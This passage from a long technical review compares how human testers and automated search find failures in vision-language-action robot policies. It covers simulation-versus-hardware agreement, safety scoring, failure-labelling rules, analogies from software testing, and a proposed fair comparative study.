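A program can also choose tests for a real robot, which helps separate the effect of who chooses a test from the effect of where it runs. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π₀ on three tasks for a UR5e arm: picking up a blue block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot before putting a green block inside.

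They varied the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the table's height over a two-inch range, and the position of one camera. An operator ran the policy once in each of the 2,331 combinations that the arm could reach and scored how far it got. Each trial took about a minute, including resetting the scene.

The algorithm begins with 30 random trials and then picks the others one at a time. After each trial, it updates a statistical model that predicts the policy's score in every combination. The version that did best overall uses four small neural networks and picks the combination with the highest value of

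$$\alpha(x) = H[y \mid x] - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[ H[y \mid x, \omega] \big],$$

where $y$ is the score in combination $x$, $\omega$ stands for one of the networks, and $H$ measures uncertainty. Suppose, to keep it simple, that a trial can only succeed or fail. In one combination, two networks are certain of success and two are certain of failure. Together they give a forecast of 50%, which has an uncertainty of one bit, while each network alone has none, so $\alpha = 1$. In another combination, all four networks forecast 50%. The uncertainty is one bit both together and individually, so $\alpha = 0$. The algorithm runs the first combination, since the result will show which networks are wrong. FATE-VLA's score, by contrast, increasingly favours the scenes where failure seems most likely.

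Liao and colleagues compared several versions of this method with random selection. One version came from *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which used a similar approach to decide which policy to run on which task. With a budget of 100 trials, the active versions typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random selection to predict the average scores equally accurately. They needed 50 to 65 fewer to match it on a measure that also rewards a realistic estimate of uncertainty.

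The team measured these savings after completing all 2,331 trials, by having the algorithm choose among the stored results. This assumes that the policy does much the same thing every time in the same conditions, which Liao and colleagues say they observed. The random baseline also used a different statistical model from the best active version, so part of the advantage may come from better predictions rather than a better choice of trials. The team did not compare the algorithm's choices with a person's.

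Across the full set of trials, the object's position affected the scores most, the camera's position somewhat less, and the table's height least. Majumdar and colleagues had found that table height strongly affected a different policy, but the order depends on how far each thing is moved. In this study, the untrained table height was only an inch from the trained ones, while the untrained camera position was about two and a half feet from the trained ones.

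Liao and colleagues write that the effects of several changes roughly add up, but their scores for the pot task include an exception. With the camera behind the scene, the policy averaged 4.06 out of 6 on the highest table and 3.43 on the lowest. With the camera on the right, it averaged 3.83 on the highest table and 1.00 on the lowest. If the effects had added up, the last score would have been about 3.2. All of these table heights and camera positions had appeared in the training demonstrations. A person who lowered the table and moved the camera only in separate tests would have seen only the two small declines.

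This is a geometric weakness, and it appeared on a real robot with a person resetting every scene and scoring every attempt. Using hardware and human judges is therefore not enough to produce semantic findings. The operators could not improvise, and the scoring had no category for reaching for the wrong object, so that error would have been recorded only as a low score.

### A comparison from software testing

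Software engineers have made the kind of direct comparison that robotics lacks. *Finding Faults* (Ciupa, Meyer and colleagues, 2008) compared automated tests, manual tests and bug reports from users. The study used Eiffel, a programming language in which programmers write contracts. A contract states what must be true before and after a routine, or small unit of code, runs. For example, a routine that deposits money in a bank account might require the amount to be positive.

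Their program, AutoTest, calls routines with random inputs, mixed with extreme values such as the largest possible whole number. It uses contracts as the success check, reporting a failure when an input meets a routine's requirements but the routine then breaks a contract or crashes.

AutoTest found 165 faults in 39 classes, or groups of related routines, from a widely used Eiffel library. The researchers collected 28 usable bug reports on the same library from 2005 to 2007. They also gave 13 computer science students two hours to find faults in three classes, after planting faults in two of them. AutoTest ran for 90 minutes on each of the three. One person sorted the faults into 21 categories by cause. The table shows some of the categories where the library results differ most.

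| Kind of fault | AutoTest (165 faults) | Users (28 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Contract overlooks empty or extreme values | 49 | 0 |
| Routine depends on another faulty routine | 54 | 0 |
| Code overlooks a possible case | 4 | 7 |
| Infinite loop | 0 | 4 |
| Missing condition on the result | 0 | 3 |
| Requirement on the input is too strict | 0 | 2 |

AutoTest found mostly faults in contracts, while users reported mostly faults in implementation code. A raw count of faults can mislead, because about a third of those AutoTest found were in routines that failed because they relied on another faulty routine, so one repair might remove several of them.

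AutoTest's success check accounts for some of the zeros. AutoTest cannot distinguish a routine that never finishes from one that is just slow, so it leaves these cases for a person to inspect. When a requirement is too strict, AutoTest counts the rejected input as an unfair test and tries another. This rule prevents false alarms, but it also keeps AutoTest from finding requirements that are too strict.

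To measure how much AutoTest's findings overlapped with users' reports, Ciupa and colleagues reran it on only the classes with user reports. It found 268 faults, but only 4 of the 25 user-reported faults it could process. The researchers considered 183 of the 268 faults debatable because they came from file and operating-system errors. Excluding those, AutoTest still found roughly 80 faults that no user had reported.

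AutoTest's findings overlapped much more with the students' than with the users'. Together, the students found 14 faults, and AutoTest found 9 of these and 2 others. The students and AutoTest tested the same classes and checked them against the same contracts, whereas users ran the library in their own programs and reported whatever bothered them. This fits the idea that searchers who share a search space and a success check find many of the same faults, although three classes are too few to establish it.

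Even then, nine of the 13 students found an infinite loop that AutoTest could not count as a failure. AutoTest also missed two faults in a small bank-account class, each of which eight students found, although it usually finds faults of that kind easily. It probably did not generate the right inputs in time.

Ciupa and colleagues conclude that no technique finds every fault that another finds. They still recommend running AutoTest before human testing, because it found most of the students' faults without any human effort.

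The students' results also depend heavily on counting them as a group. The average student found just over four faults, and six of the 14 faults were each found by only one student. AutoTest's results varied too. In a longer study, *On the number and nature of faults found by random testing* (2011), Ciupa, Pretschner and colleagues tested 27 classes for 1,215 hours, with 30 different random starting points for each class. The number of faults was predictable, but the faults themselves differed between runs.

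### What carries over to robots

The most useful lesson for robot testing is to have people and programs test the same system, then compare the causes of the failures they find as well as the totals. Counting the failure classes that both found would also help engineers estimate how many neither had found. The comparison needs several testers and several runs of the search, because one group's session in a kitchen might be as incomplete as the work of one student, who found less than a third of what all the students found together.

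The success check has a similar effect in robot testing. Q-DEG scores an environment zero when every rollout fails. Like AutoTest's rejection of inputs, this rule discards some real weaknesses along with the unfair tests. The infinite loop is less useful for predicting what robot searches miss, because ROBOGATE records a timeout as a failure. A program with that rule would count a frozen robot as a failure, even if it could not identify the cause.

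These proportions do not carry over to robot manipulation. The students were not professional testers, the researchers had planted some of the faults, and users report only problems that they notice and consider worth reporting. Many of AutoTest's discoveries concerned empty references and extreme whole numbers, which have no close equivalent in manipulation tasks. The students could also run a test as quickly as AutoTest could, on exactly the same code. A person testing a real arm spends about a minute on each trial, and the physics differ from those in the simulator that a program uses.

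Deciding when two failures have the same cause is the hardest part to reproduce. In a conventional program, an engineer can change a line of code and see which failures disappear, but a neural network has no equivalent line to change. If an arm drops a deformed bottle and later drops a full one, retraining on the first failure may not fix the second. Even if it does, the new demonstrations could have improved the policy's grip in general. Robot researchers can still sort failures by cause, but they must rely much more on controlled changes to the scene and on people's judgement of the videos.

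## Whether failures found in simulation occur on the real robot

Before engineers sort simulated failures by cause, they need to know whether the same failures happen on a real robot. A false alarm is a failure that happens in simulation but not on hardware. False alarms would weaken the case for automated search, since some of the edge cases it finds would not occur on the real robot. A missed failure happens on hardware but not in simulation. Automated search cannot find it however many simulated trials it runs, so missed failures would strengthen the case for human testers.

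### The same layouts in simulation and on a real arm

The most direct evidence comes from paired attempts. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of a real setup with the low-cost SO-101 arm, then ran five policies on 45 layouts of household objects, once in the simulator and once on the real arm. Outlines of the simulated objects, overlaid on the overhead camera's image, showed where to put the real ones. The tasks were to put one or four objects in a bin, place an object next to another or between two others, and move an object in a given direction.

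Four of the policies were VLAs that Hickok fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes code to move the arm and uses one of the VLAs, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published success and agreement counts.

| Policy | Successes in simulation (of 45) | Successes on the arm (of 45) | Succeeded only in simulation | Succeeded only on the arm |
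|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 | 10 | 1 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 11 | 5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 17 | 3 |
| π₀.₅ | 22 | 8 | 15 | 1 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

All five policies succeeded more often in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but they ranked in the same order in both. The paired attempts had the same outcome 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the policy. The policy succeeded in simulation but failed on the arm in 57 pairs, and the reverse happened in only 10.

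Missed failures were therefore common. Of the 146 failures on the real arm, 57 (39%) had been successes in simulation. False alarms were rarer, since 89 of the 99 attempts that failed in simulation (90%) also failed on the arm. That rate is less impressive given that the arm failed in 65% of all attempts. MolmoAct2, which failed at nearly everything, contributed 34 of the 89. For Galaxea 0.5, the best of the four VLAs, 5 of 15 simulated failures did not recur on the arm.

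With only one attempt in each setting, some disagreements must be due to chance. If a policy succeeds half the time on a layout both in simulation and on hardware, the two outcomes will differ in half of its pairs. But chance would produce about as many disagreements in one direction as in the other, so it could explain most of the 10 in one direction but not why there were 57 in the other.

Hickok attributes much of the gap to the bin. The real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm could easily knock it out of place. An attempt fails if the bin moves more than half an inch. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three real ones. Of the agent's 16 failures on the real arm, five came from knocking the bin.

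The bin can explain only part of the gap. The five policies together had 47 fewer successes on the real arm than in simulation, and 24 of those losses were in the bin tasks. Another likely cause is that Hickok had shrunk many of the larger objects in simulation to between 0.7 and 0.9 of their real size, which presumably made them easier to grasp and to fit between others. The real arm also stood in a room that was new to the policies, while the simulated attempts used familiar surroundings. In a separate simulated test, Galaxea 0.5 and GR00T N1.7 did about as well with unfamiliar backgrounds as with familiar ones, so the room may have mattered little for those two.

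An engineer could correct the bin's mass in the simulator in a minute, but only after someone saw the real bin slide. Hickok also chose the 45 layouts to cover the tasks and objects evenly, not because the policies failed on them, so we cannot infer from the 90% how often failures found by a search would recur on the real robot.

### Unsafe behaviour that the simulator did not show

A policy can complete a task and still knock something over on the way. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores task completion and safety separately. In simulation, a program checks at every step whether the robot has broken a rule, such as dropping or toppling an object. On the real robot, a Franka arm, an operator judges whether it has broken a rule.

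The comparison covered three vision-language-action models on one "Clutter" scene and one "Cabinet" scene. In the Clutter scene, the arm has to take an object out from among crowded tableware. In this Cabinet scene, it has to open a drawer and keep the drawer's path clear. In simulation, each model made 30 attempts at each original scene and 30 more with the object recoloured or the objects moved. Each model did the same on the real arm, so there were 180 attempts per task in simulation and 180 on the arm.

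| Task and setting | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Not completed, safe | Not completed, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, simulation | 98 | 0 | 82 | 0 |
| Clutter, real arm | 69 | 30 | 54 | 27 |
| Cabinet, simulation | 29 | 4 | 105 | 42 |
| Cabinet, real arm | 33 | 2 | 81 | 64 |

The study's summary table gives percentages for only the first three of these outcomes, and the fourth appears only in the full counts. The "completed unsafely" category includes only 32 of the 123 unsafe attempts on the real arm.

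In the Clutter scene, the policies completed the task 98 times in simulation and 99 times on the arm, though the counts for individual policies differed by up to eleven attempts. Comparing only completions would miss a larger error in the simulator, which showed no unsafe attempts, while the operator counted 57 on the arm. Of those, 53 happened after somebody had recoloured or moved the objects.

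More simulated trials would probably not have helped. Across all 55 Clutter tasks in the benchmark, four fine-tuned policies touched the objects in 2,994 simulated attempts and never broke a safety rule. The simulated tableware may be too hard to topple, or the program may apply the rules less strictly than the operator. Peng and colleagues did not test these explanations, and they caution that the real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones.

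On Cabinet, simulation overestimated unsafe attempts in some cases and underestimated them in others. When the objects changed, π₀.₅'s unsafe attempts fell from 6 to 4 out of 30 in simulation but rose from 4 to 19 on the real arm. GR00T N1.6's fell from 12 to 9 in simulation and from 21 to 4 on the real arm. Across the twelve combinations of policy, task and condition, the simulated and real rates of task completion had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean they rise and fall together exactly. For unsafe attempts, the correlation was 0.09, close to no relationship.

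A policy can still make the same kind of mistake on the real robot as in simulation. GR00T N1.6, for example, knocked an object over before opening the drawer in both. Peng and colleagues conclude that the simulator can show what a policy does wrong without showing how often.

### Searched failures that people re-created on hardware

Neither comparison involved an automated search. To measure how many failures found by search are false alarms, someone has to recreate the conditions on a real robot. Two older studies did this, but neither tested a learned policy on a robot arm, so they are mainly of historical interest.

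*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) searched for failures of shared control, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while a program guesses which object they want and helps them reach it. The search varied object positions and a simulated person's steering errors to find scenes in which the arm took longest to reach the right object, up to a limit of ten seconds. It kept the slowest scene for each combination of conditions, such as steering error and distance between objects.

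The most surprising failure occurred when the simulated person steered almost perfectly. When one bottle stood close behind another, the arm got stuck at the nearer one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this partly to the assistance program, which became too confident that any object the arm came near was the target. The simulated person also pushed more gently as the arm approached each point on the planned path, so the program's pull towards the wrong bottle cancelled the push. When they simulated a full push instead, the arm came free. A real user could therefore always reach the right bottle eventually, but would have to push against the robot's assistance.

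Fontaine and Nikolaidis re-created some of the failures their search found in simulation on a real arm with a real joystick, and published a video. They do not report how many failures they tried, how they chose them or how many recurred. The person at the joystick was reproducing a known failure, so the video cannot show whether an ordinary user would steer that way. They suggest testing this by placing objects as in the failed scenes and watching how participants behave.

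In a second experiment in the same study, the search ran 20,000 scenes with an obstacle in front of the goal and found a few collisions for one of the two assistance programs. These were false alarms, caused by the simulator occasionally lagging in sending commands to the arm. The search kept collisions in a separate part of its records, where hardly any other results competed with them, so even a collision caused by a rare glitch had a good chance of being saved.

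Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, searched for failures of a camera-guided policy that drove a one-tenth-scale car past other vehicles. They set up the worst predicted scene with the real car, and it crashed. They write that the predicted failures correspond to real ones, but they don't report how many scenes they tried or how many ended in a crash. They also tested their method on a group of small mobile robots. They tested the two grasping tasks, with a box and a mug, only in simulation.

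Dawson and colleagues give counts only for random conditions, not for those found by search. The original driving policy failed in 4.4% of 1,000 simulated trials but in five of 20 trials (25%) with the real car. If the true rate were 4.4%, only about one in 700 sets of 20 trials would have five or more failures. This is another case of failures missed in simulation, and it doesn't show how often the failures found by search recur on the real car.

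In later work on manipulation, Goel and colleagues printed four deformed objects, and real robot arms failed on them. Majumdar and colleagues checked only changes that engineers had listed. Measuring how often failures found by automated search recur on real robots would require a larger set of failures chosen by a stated rule, such as taking every tenth scene in the search program's output.

### Why the worst simulated scenes look worse than they are

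Even with a perfect simulator, many searched failures would seem to fade on hardware. Suppose a program tries 1,000 scenes four times each, and the policy has the same 30% chance of failing in every one. The chance of exactly three failures in four rollouts is

$$4 \times 0.3^3 \times 0.7 = 0.0756,$$

so about 76 scenes will show a failure rate of 75% by luck alone. These scenes would get the highest failure score in Q-DEG, which gives no credit when all four rollouts fail. An engineer who set them up on a real arm would see the policy fail about 30% of the time and might wrongly blame the simulator.

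The remedy is to run each selected scene again and judge it only by the new rollouts. In 20 rollouts, a scene with a true failure rate of 30% will fail about six times. Its chance of failing 15 times or more is below one in 20,000, so a scene that does so is almost certainly harder than the rest. Testing 76 scenes this way takes 1,520 rollouts, which would take less than an hour in simulation at the speed Kim reports for ROBOGATE, but about 25 hours on a real arm at one minute per rollout. It therefore makes sense to use simulation first to remove the scenes that failed often only by chance.

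Fresh rollouts do not remove errors in the simulator, which will usually produce the same false failure each time. An optimiser may even favour scenes with such errors. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 scenes expose a real weakness and fail 70% of the time, while in five others the simulator miscalculates the contact between finger and object, so the object always slips. Only one in eleven of the troublesome scenes is then a simulator error, but a program that reports the ten scenes with the highest failure rates will include all five errors, so half of the failures it reports will be false. This risk for simulated contact is an inference from how such programs choose scenes, but the collisions caused by lag show that a search can at least store a simulator's mistakes.

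Dawson and colleagues suggest that the randomness in their search protects against this. Their program does not simply look for the worst scene. It draws scenes $\phi$ with probability

$$p(\phi) \propto p_0(\phi)\, e^{-[J^* - J(\phi)]_+},$$

where $p_0$ is how likely the scene is in ordinary use, $J$ is how badly the policy does in it, and $J^*$ is the threshold for a failure. The brackets stand for a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and flattens out at −1 for negative ones. As a result, mild outcomes quickly lose weight, but a failure far beyond the threshold gets at most about 2.7 times the weight of one right at it. A freakish simulated crash therefore cannot dominate the search through its severity alone. The random steps also make the program less likely to settle in a very small region of conditions where only a quirk of the simulator causes the failure.

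The randomness that steers the program away from narrow quirks could make it miss weaknesses, because a real edge case may also occupy a very small region. Dawson and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms their method avoids.

Repeated trials on a real robot are the only direct check on the simulator. They should include the unaltered scene, to show whether the change made any difference, and several attempts at each scene. In ten attempts, a scene with a true failure rate of 30% has only about a 1% chance of producing seven or more failures. The engineer also has to include some scenes where the robot succeeded in simulation, because trials of simulated failures alone can reveal false alarms but not failures that the simulator missed.

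### Which classes of failure each error affects

The evidence that simulation misses real failures is strongest where weight and contact matter. The light bin shows directly that a wrong mass in the simulator can hide failures, and the tableware that never toppled is weaker evidence that simulators hide them. Neither study varied mass or friction in small steps, so it is only an inference that simulators generally miss edge cases involving force.

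Simulation probably also misses some recovery breakdowns, because many of them begin with a slip or a knock. If the object never slips in simulation, nobody sees whether the policy would carry on with an empty gripper. This too is an inference, because neither study counted recoveries both in simulation and on the real robot.

Some affordance errors may not show up in simulation because of how engineers model objects. Every simulated object in Hickok's benchmark is a rigid body. A bottle modeled this way would have its cap fused to the neck, so the gripper could lift it by the cap and the program would record a success. The same motion would fail on a real bottle with a loose cap. An engineer could model the cap as a separate part, but would have to think of doing so beforehand.

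Semantic confusions seem to carry over better. Hickok also trained one version of GR00T N1.6 on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones, tested each in its own setting, and sorted the failures on the spatial tasks by hand. The wrong object was involved in 21% of failures on the real arm and 24% in simulation. With unfamiliar kinds of object, these shares rose to 37% and 49%, respectively. Simulation can therefore produce this kind of failure in roughly realistic proportions, though someone has to label the failures to identify it. But in the 144 tasks where both versions failed, they failed in the same way only 47% of the time, barely more often than expected by chance. The simulator may not be the cause of this mismatch, because the two versions were trained on different demonstrations.

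False alarms are most likely among failures that depend on a narrow range of positions or forces, though this is an inference. If a simulated policy fails only when a bottle stands within a strip two millimetres wide, a small error in how the simulator models the finger or its friction could create, move or remove that strip. A broad weakness, such as an inability to lift anything over a high rim, would remain despite errors of that size.

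A single successful trial on hardware does not prove that an edge case found in simulation was a false alarm. The real robot may also fail when the bottle is in a narrow strip of positions, but the person who set up the scene may have put it three millimetres from the simulated position, outside that strip. To check, they would have to try several positions on either side, with repeats at each, which is the kind of slow work that led engineers to use simulation.

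## Why the published results cannot be compared directly, and a study that could

Engineers could not tell from published work whether people and programs find different kinds of failure, even if they knew which simulated failures also happen on real robots. Typical human and automated studies differ in much more than whether a person or a program chooses the tests. The table lists eight other differences and how each could bias a comparison.

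| Difference | Typical human study | Typical automated search | Probable bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A VLA that accepts any instruction | A VLA trained for the benchmark, or a policy without language | More semantic confusions for people |
| Task | Made up on the spot | Fixed and close to the training tasks | More semantic confusions and affordance errors for people |
| Where the robot runs | On real hardware | Mostly in simulation | More force failures for people, more false edge cases for programs |
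| Search space | Wording, objects and interruptions, but little fine control of mass or shape | A list of finely adjustable settings | Each finds only what it can change, which exaggerates the difference |
| Number of trials | Tens to hundreds | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Rare failures look like a speciality of programs |
| Success check | A person who can object to anything | A rule in code | Programs miss or fail to identify confusions and dangerous handling |
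| Labelling rule | What looked wrong to the tester | Which setting the program changed | More recovery breakdowns for people, more edge cases for programs |
| Publication | Failures that seemed striking | Failures that the tool was built to find | Exaggerates the difference |

Testing on hardware partly biases the results against the common claim, because it lets human testers see force failures, which programs are supposed to be better at finding. The other seven differences all tend to make the claim look true, even if people and programs would find the same failures under equal conditions.

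Selective publication is especially hard to correct for because outsiders cannot reanalyse failures that a laboratory never published. Goel and colleagues report failures caused by shape because their tool changes only shapes. *I-FailSense*, a 2025 study of automatic failure detection, reports that most existing work on failures focuses on control errors, such as imprecise movements. If so, published failure counts probably understate semantic confusions, whether human testers or automated search ran the tests.

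### The same model with opposite kinds of failure

*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two VLAs, π₀.₅ and APT, on one real robot. APT first learns to move using only images, then learns to connect its movements with instructions. The team chose this order to keep the policy from ignoring the instructions.

The robot had two jobs: putting items in a storage box and closing it, and placing a vegetable on a plate. Both policies succeeded in at least 80% of trials on each job, and they did about equally well when a person gave them the two instructions one after the other. Xu and colleagues then combined both jobs into a single instruction and ran each policy 20 times.

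π₀.₅ failed all 20 trials, and every failure was related to language. In 12, it carried out the wrong job or switched between jobs at the wrong time. In the other eight, it misidentified an object or destination within a job. In one of the trials, it put the items for both jobs in the box and stopped. APT succeeded in 13 trials. It had six language-related failures and one physical failure.

With the same robot and objects, a tester who gave π₀.₅ the same two jobs in separate instructions would have seen few of these failures. Someone who tested only π₀.₅ and gave it both jobs in one instruction might conclude that VLAs mainly fail at language.

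Results also depend on the objects and surroundings. In a simulated test by Xu and colleagues, π₀.₅ followed the instruction 98% of the time with familiar objects and completed the task 84% of the time. With unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar surroundings, these rates fell to 62% and 50%. Assuming the policy never completed a task when it misunderstood the instruction, such misunderstandings caused about one in eight failures in the familiar scenes and three in four in the unfamiliar ones.

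*Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) also used π₀.₅ but found mostly physical failures. Its training method, AFIL, teaches a policy to avoid the movements that led to earlier failures. To collect those failures, the team ran the policy on its tasks without choosing scenes to make it fail. A vision-language model then labelled a random sample by the earliest meaningful error, and people corrected the labels. Failed grasps made up 63.0% of the sample, and the robot attempted no action in 22.6%. It went for the wrong object in only 5.2%.

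The published counts are inconsistent, however. The text describes 150 failed episodes, which the team divided into 424 video segments, one per attempt. According to the text, the team assigned each episode a single root cause to avoid counting repeated attempts more than once. But the counts in the table add up to 424, all labeled as episodes.

The percentages therefore probably describe attempts, so a robot that missed the same cube five times would count as five failed grasps. The 22 wrong-object segments could come from only a few of the 150 episodes or from as many as 22, which would be 15%. Even 15% is far below the 100% in Xu's combined task.

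Yu and Qiu also tested π₀.₅, and grasping problems dominated their results as well. No person or program searched for failures in any of these three studies, so the different mixes of failures must come from the robots, training, tasks and labels. A difference of that size between a human study and an automated one would therefore not show that the type of searcher affected the results.

### Early failures hide later ones

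A policy that puts everything in the box never lowers a vegetable onto a plate, so a tester cannot learn whether it would have dropped the vegetable. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a simulated robot that moves around a kitchen. A planning program chose each step, and a VLA carried it out.

The robot failed in 81 of 100 episodes. Wang and colleagues attributed 17 failures to planning, 21 to navigation and 43 to manipulation. They then left the VLA unchanged but added tools for planning, memory, positioning and the final alignment of the gripper. In the same 100 starting scenes, the robot failed 53 times, once in planning, five times in navigation and 47 times in manipulation.

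Manipulation's share of the failures rose from 53% to 89%, although the robot as a whole had become much better. Twelve episodes that had failed at planning or navigation now failed at manipulation, because the robot got far enough to make a physical mistake.

The same effect could bias a comparison between people and programs. A person who invents unusual instructions may make the policy fail so early that its physical weaknesses never appear. A program that always uses the training instruction lets the policy reach the object, where its shape and weight begin to matter. The person would report semantic confusions and the program edge cases, even though the policy had both weaknesses.

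### One episode under three labelling rules

Suppose someone tells a robot to put the water bottle in the bowl. The arm reaches for the soy sauce and touches it, then turns to the water bottle and picks it up. The bottle is full and slips from the gripper. The empty gripper continues to the bowl and opens.

If the rule is to label the earliest visible error, a failure that begins with the arm reaching for the wrong bottle is a semantic confusion. *FailPatch* (2026), a method for correcting VLAs, uses a similar rule, marking the first visible wrong action even if the robot could still have succeeded afterwards.

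If the rule is to label the final symptom, the same episode is a recovery breakdown, because the robot carried on with an empty gripper.

Wang and colleagues' rule gives a third answer. They disregard an error if the robot corrects it, and label the earliest uncorrected error that prevents success. The arm eventually picked up the water bottle, so its mistake with the soy sauce does not count. The slip is then the cause of the failure, and the episode is a force edge case if the robot can hold slightly lighter bottles. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents carry out science experiments, also disregards corrected errors and rules out labelling by the last visible symptom.

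If a human study counted this episode by its final symptom and an automated study counted it by its cause, the totals would appear to support the common claim, even though both methods had found the same failure.

Labelling is even harder when it is unclear which error caused the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of software agents, distinguishes the earliest step that put a run off course from the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In a simulator, an engineer can test each possible cause. They could rerun the episode without the soy sauce, then put it back and rerun the episode with a lighter water bottle. If the robot succeeds only with the lighter bottle, the detour to the soy sauce probably did not cause the failure.

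### How many trials it takes to see a rare failure

The number of trials can make a rare failure look like one that only programs can find. If a failure has probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ trials is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

In 300 trials, about as many as in the Pennsylvania kitchen, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 trials, but only a 26% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 1,000. A program that runs 10,000 simulated trials has a better than 99.99% chance of encountering the rarer failure, even if it chooses scenes at random, and will encounter it about ten times on average.

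The calculation assumes that the simulator can produce the failure, which is not so when, for example, its bin is too heavy to slide.

It also assumes that nobody is trying to cause the failure. Suppose a person suspects that the policy confuses two similar bottles and sets up a scene where this happens one time in five. Ten trials then give an 89% chance of seeing the confusion, even if it would occur only once in 1,000 ordinary trials. A search program can raise the odds in the same way once it has found a promising region. The important question is whether people are better at raising the odds of some classes of failure and programs are better at others. A comparison can answer this only if it gives both the same number of trials.

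Hickok notes that hardware studies can typically run only tens of rollouts per condition. A failure that occurs once in 100 trials has a 74% chance of not appearing in 30 rollouts, so its absence from a human study is weak evidence that people cannot find it.

### A study with people and programs in both settings

A fair study would test the same policy on hardware and in simulation, and in each setting have people choose one set of tests and programs choose another. Comparing people with programs in the same setting would show whether it matters who chooses the tests, and comparing each group's results on hardware and in simulation would show whether the setting matters.

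The policy should be a VLA that does well on ordinary versions of its tasks. If it failed nearly everywhere, as OpenVLA did in FATE-VLA's tests, even random trials would find many failures. The researchers would need to repeat the study with another VLA before drawing conclusions about VLAs in general.

People and programs would choose from the same list of permitted changes. The list could include the wording of the instruction, a set of objects that exist in both real and simulated form, their positions and weights, the friction of their surfaces, the lights and the cameras. It should also allow one disturbance per rollout, such as moving a bowl at a chosen moment. On hardware, an assistant would set up every scene, whether a person or a program had chosen it. In simulation, people would use a simple control panel to make the same changes as the program.

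The human testers and the search program would also receive the same information after each rollout, including the video, so the program would need a vision-language model that can process the video and generate the next test.

The researchers should also check that the robot can physically complete each test. Hickok had a person steer the arm by remote control to confirm that it could grasp every object in the benchmark, so that failures would be due to the policy rather than the hardware. The same check would work in this study for every scene in which the policy fails.

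#### Trials, time and preparation

Suppose that in each setting, six people and six independent runs of the program each complete 200 rollouts, with a different group of people in each setting. That makes 24 sessions and 4,800 rollouts, half of them on hardware. At a minute each, the hardware rollouts would take 40 hours.

Equal numbers of trials would remove one of the program's main advantages, its speed, so the study should also include a simulated comparison with equal time. A person would need more than three hours to run 200 rollouts at a minute each. At the speed Kim reports for ROBOGATE, a program could run about 7,000 in that time, although rollouts with a large VLA would probably be slower.

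Preparation time is harder to count fairly. In *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (2014), Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues asked 70 students and professionals to find faults in a text editor in 90 minutes. Half improvised their tests, while the others had to write test cases and run them within the same 90 minutes. The improvisers found an average of 8.3 faults each, and the others found 1.8. In an earlier experiment with the same editor, Itkonen and colleagues did not count the time spent writing test cases and found no significant difference in the number of faults.

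Afzal's experiment shows how much it could matter how preparation time is counted, though both groups were human, so it is not evidence about automated search. For an automated search, preparation includes building the simulator and writing the search program, which may take far longer than running the tests. The researchers should report this time separately, because a laboratory that already has a simulator can ignore most of it.

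Afzal and colleagues also recorded how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each fault. Faults that required three or more conditions made up 10% of those the improvisers found and 3% of those the others found. A robot study could use the same measure to test whether programs are better at finding unusual combinations. A failure caused by dim light alone would count as one condition, while a failure that required both a low table and a camera on the right would count as two.

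#### Repeats and blind labels

The researchers would repeat each selected test in both settings, along with an unaltered version. If they selected up to ten failures per session by a rule fixed in advance and repeated each ten times on hardware, they would need up to 2,400 more real rollouts. This would bring the study's total to as many as 4,800, less than half of what RoboColosseum's operators ran, not counting unaltered scenes and tests of neighbouring conditions.

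The people labelling the failures should not know whether a person or a program chose each test. Wang and colleagues similarly hid the robot's configuration from three reviewers and asked them to sort 30 failures into detailed categories. All three agreed on 24. Blind labelling is therefore practical, although an oddly worded instruction might still reveal that a program wrote it. Labellers could classify every episode by both its earliest unresolved error and its final symptom. If the failures found by people and programs differed under only one of these rules, the difference might come from the labels.

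#### Which results would favour each view

The researchers should write down their predictions before they start. The table gives the clearest possible outcomes.

| Result after repeats and blind labelling | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| In both settings, people find semantic confusions, affordance errors and recovery breakdowns that programs miss, and programs find edge cases that people miss | The common claim |
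| People on hardware find most of the real failure classes, and the other sessions add few | Relying mainly on people and real robots |
| Programs in simulation find most of the classes that anyone finds, and those failures recur on the real arm | Relying mainly on automated search |
| People and programs find much the same classes within each setting, and both lose the same classes when the researchers shorten the list of permitted changes | The search space decides what is found |

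To test the prediction about the search space, the researchers would need extra sessions in which people and programs could change only positions, shapes and weights. They could run these in simulation to save time. If the common claim about people's strengths is right, people should still notice more affordance errors and recovery breakdowns than programs do. If the search space matters most, both sets of findings should shift towards problems with geometry and force.

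The results might also fit none of the views. For example, human testers and automated search might find the same classes of failure as each other in each setting, but different classes on hardware than in simulation. Much of the apparent difference between them in the published work could then come from whether the tests ran on hardware or in simulation.

### Estimating how many classes both methods missed

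If people and programs test the same policy, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many failure classes remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing some fish and then checking what share of a later catch is marked.

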